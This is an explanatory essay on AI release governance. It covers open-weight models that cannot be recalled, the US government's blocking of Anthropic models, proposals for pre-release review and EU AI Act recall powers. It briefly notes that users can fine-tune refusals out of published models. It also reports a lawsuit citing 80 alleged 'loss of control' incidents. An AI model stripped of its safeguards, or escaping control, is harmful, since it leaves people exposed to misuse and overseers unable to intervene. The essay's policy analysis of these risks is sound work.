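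### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can add a filter, ban a user or withdraw the model when something goes wrong. It loses these options if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with enough computing power can then run the model. People can copy the files within minutes and keep them on machines the developer doesn't know about. Deleting the original download page doesn't remove those copies.

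Most of the arguments in a Safeguards Report no longer hold once a developer releases a model's weights. The developer can't monitor people who run the model themselves, or limit access to those it trusts. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can train it further to comply. OpenAI's framework therefore requires a new assessment if releasing an existing model's weights would make earlier reports on that model inapplicable. When OpenAI intends to publish a model's weights, the framework also suggests that testers fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose).

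GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) divides current safeguards into those built into the model, such as removing dangerous material from its training data, and those applied during deployment, such as monitoring and access control. Only the built-in safeguards remain once a model is published. Of these, filtering the training data is more promising than training the model to refuse, because a user has to add the missing information rather than just disable the refusals. But a user who has that information can supply it.

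A safety case for open weights has to rest almost entirely on the model's inability to do severe harm. That inability has to last for years, while people build better tools around the model and find better ways to train it. A developer could reasonably make this case for a weak model, or for one that criminals would gain little from because equally capable models were already available. The second argument is more reliable if those existing models also have open weights, because a rival might withdraw or improve a closed model.

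Open weights also have benefits. Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model to investigate the attack on its own systems. Researchers can study open models without a company's permission, and users don't risk suddenly losing access. These are good reasons to publish many models, but much weaker reasons to publish one whose dangerous abilities are still uncertain, because a developer who waits can still publish the weights later, while publishing them now can't be undone.

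### Who else can stop a release

In June 2026 the US government used an export control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the models were unavailable for nineteen days before the government lifted the order. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that universities, health systems and banks had come to depend on such models. Anthropic's customers learned without warning that the government could cut off a critical supplier, with no published criteria and no defined way to restore access.

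The shutdown shows that the US government can block a model already on the market, even though its system for checking models before release is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, issued in June, assigned the design of that system to a group led by the National Security Agency, and the White House later said that it would keep the process secret. In the meantime, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted set of users for two weeks before a wider launch.

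De Mooy thinks reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle, since governments have long reviewed other technologies with both civilian and military uses. But she objects to the secrecy. Roughly 100 organisations have early access, but the government has published no criteria for choosing them, and she expects researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups to lose out. She proposes a fixed time limit for reviews, after which the developer may release the model unless the government cites a specific legal power to restrict it. Companies would also get written reasons and a right of appeal.

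Her proposal would make it harder for officials to block a model for political reasons. Releasing by default when time runs out is riskier, because difficult models take longest to assess. If the limit were 30 days and the evaluators were still unsure on day 29, they would have to quickly find a legal power to block the release or let it go ahead. A longer limit for models that had already crossed a developer's own threshold would reduce this problem.

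Companies also have a reason to cooperate with voluntary review that has little to do with law. De Mooy suggests that developers have probably calculated that resisting the government would harm them more than complying. This gives officials considerable influence but makes it hard for outsiders to tell what those officials have asked for. Soon after the president signed the order, the administration reportedly told the federal centre that tests AI models to stop publishing its assessments.

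Courts can act too, though usually after something has gone wrong. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. A court has yet to rule on these allegations.

The European Commission has the clearest legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

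Developers don't need the European Commission's approval before a release, so its power to recall a model matters mostly once people are using it. A recall could work well for a model that runs on a company's own servers, because the company can switch it off for European customers within hours. If the company has published the weights, the Commission can make it stop distributing them, but the copies people have already downloaded will still run.
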